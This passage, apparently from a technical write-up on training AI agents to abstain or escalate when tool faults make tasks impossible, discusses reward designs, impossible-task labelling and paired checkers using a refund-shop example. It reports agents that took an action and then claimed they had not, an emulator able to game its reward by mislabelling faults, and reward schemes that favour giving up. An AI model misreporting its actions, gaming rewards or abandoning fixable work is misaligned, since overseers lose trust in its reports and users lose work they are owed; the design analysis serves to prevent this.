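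Some methods avoid labels by tying the reward for stopping to the model's success rate. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) trains search agents with a base reward for refusing, equal to 1 minus the estimated chance of a correct answer, and lowers it when the agent refuses too often. This could work badly for tool faults. An agent that always retries a timed-out payment always fails on fault G, so it would earn the full base reward for stopping there, even though it could learn to check for the refund and finish the task.

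### A reliable label and a changed checker

Faults that are deliberately made impossible to fix need a label that doesn't depend on the agent's current ability, and a checker that rewards stopping only when a fault has that label.

Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, produce such labels automatically. They run several models on a solvable task, find the tools that every successful run used, and remove them. People confirmed that over 94% of a sample of 283 such tasks were impossible. The method can mislabel a task because every successful run may use a tool that isn't necessary. If the task were only to report the price of order 1042, every model might call `get_order`. With that tool removed, the task would still be solvable using `list_orders`, which also shows the price.

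A developer who built the tools can disable every source of a fact the task needs, label the fault unfixable, and run a solver to check the label. If the solver succeeds without a lucky guess, the label is wrong.

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers a useful design for the checker. Each of its 263 pairs contains a task the agent should complete and a nearly identical one where it should stop. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so one that always quits scores zero. The best of 17 models passed 59.5% of pairs. The checker inspects the agent's actions as well as its final message, because in 2.6% of the runs where agents should have stopped, they took the action and then claimed they hadn't.

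In the refund shop, faults B and C would make a good pair because `get_order` fails the same way under both, and the agent can tell them apart only by calling `list_orders`. The checker would require a refund of $80 under B. Under C, it would require that the agent tried both lookups, paid nothing and named the failed lookups when it escalated.

### Who should place the impossible faults

An emulator rewarded for the agent's failures should not supply the labels, because wrong labels can increase its reward. If it writes fault C, a total outage, and labels it solvable, an agent that correctly escalates scores 0 and the emulator earns the full reward. If it writes fault A, a single timeout, and labels it impossible, an agent that retries and pays the $80 fails a checker that accepts only stopping. Training on these labels would teach the agent to keep trying during a total outage and give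 up after a single timeout.

The simplest solution is for software to choose the impossible runs at random before they start, at a rate the developer sets. The results from mathematics make 10% a reasonable first guess. The software then disables every source of the missing fact, applies the matching checker and excludes those runs from the emulator's reward. The error messages should use the same templates as in recoverable runs, so that the agent can't learn to recognise an impossible task from their wording.
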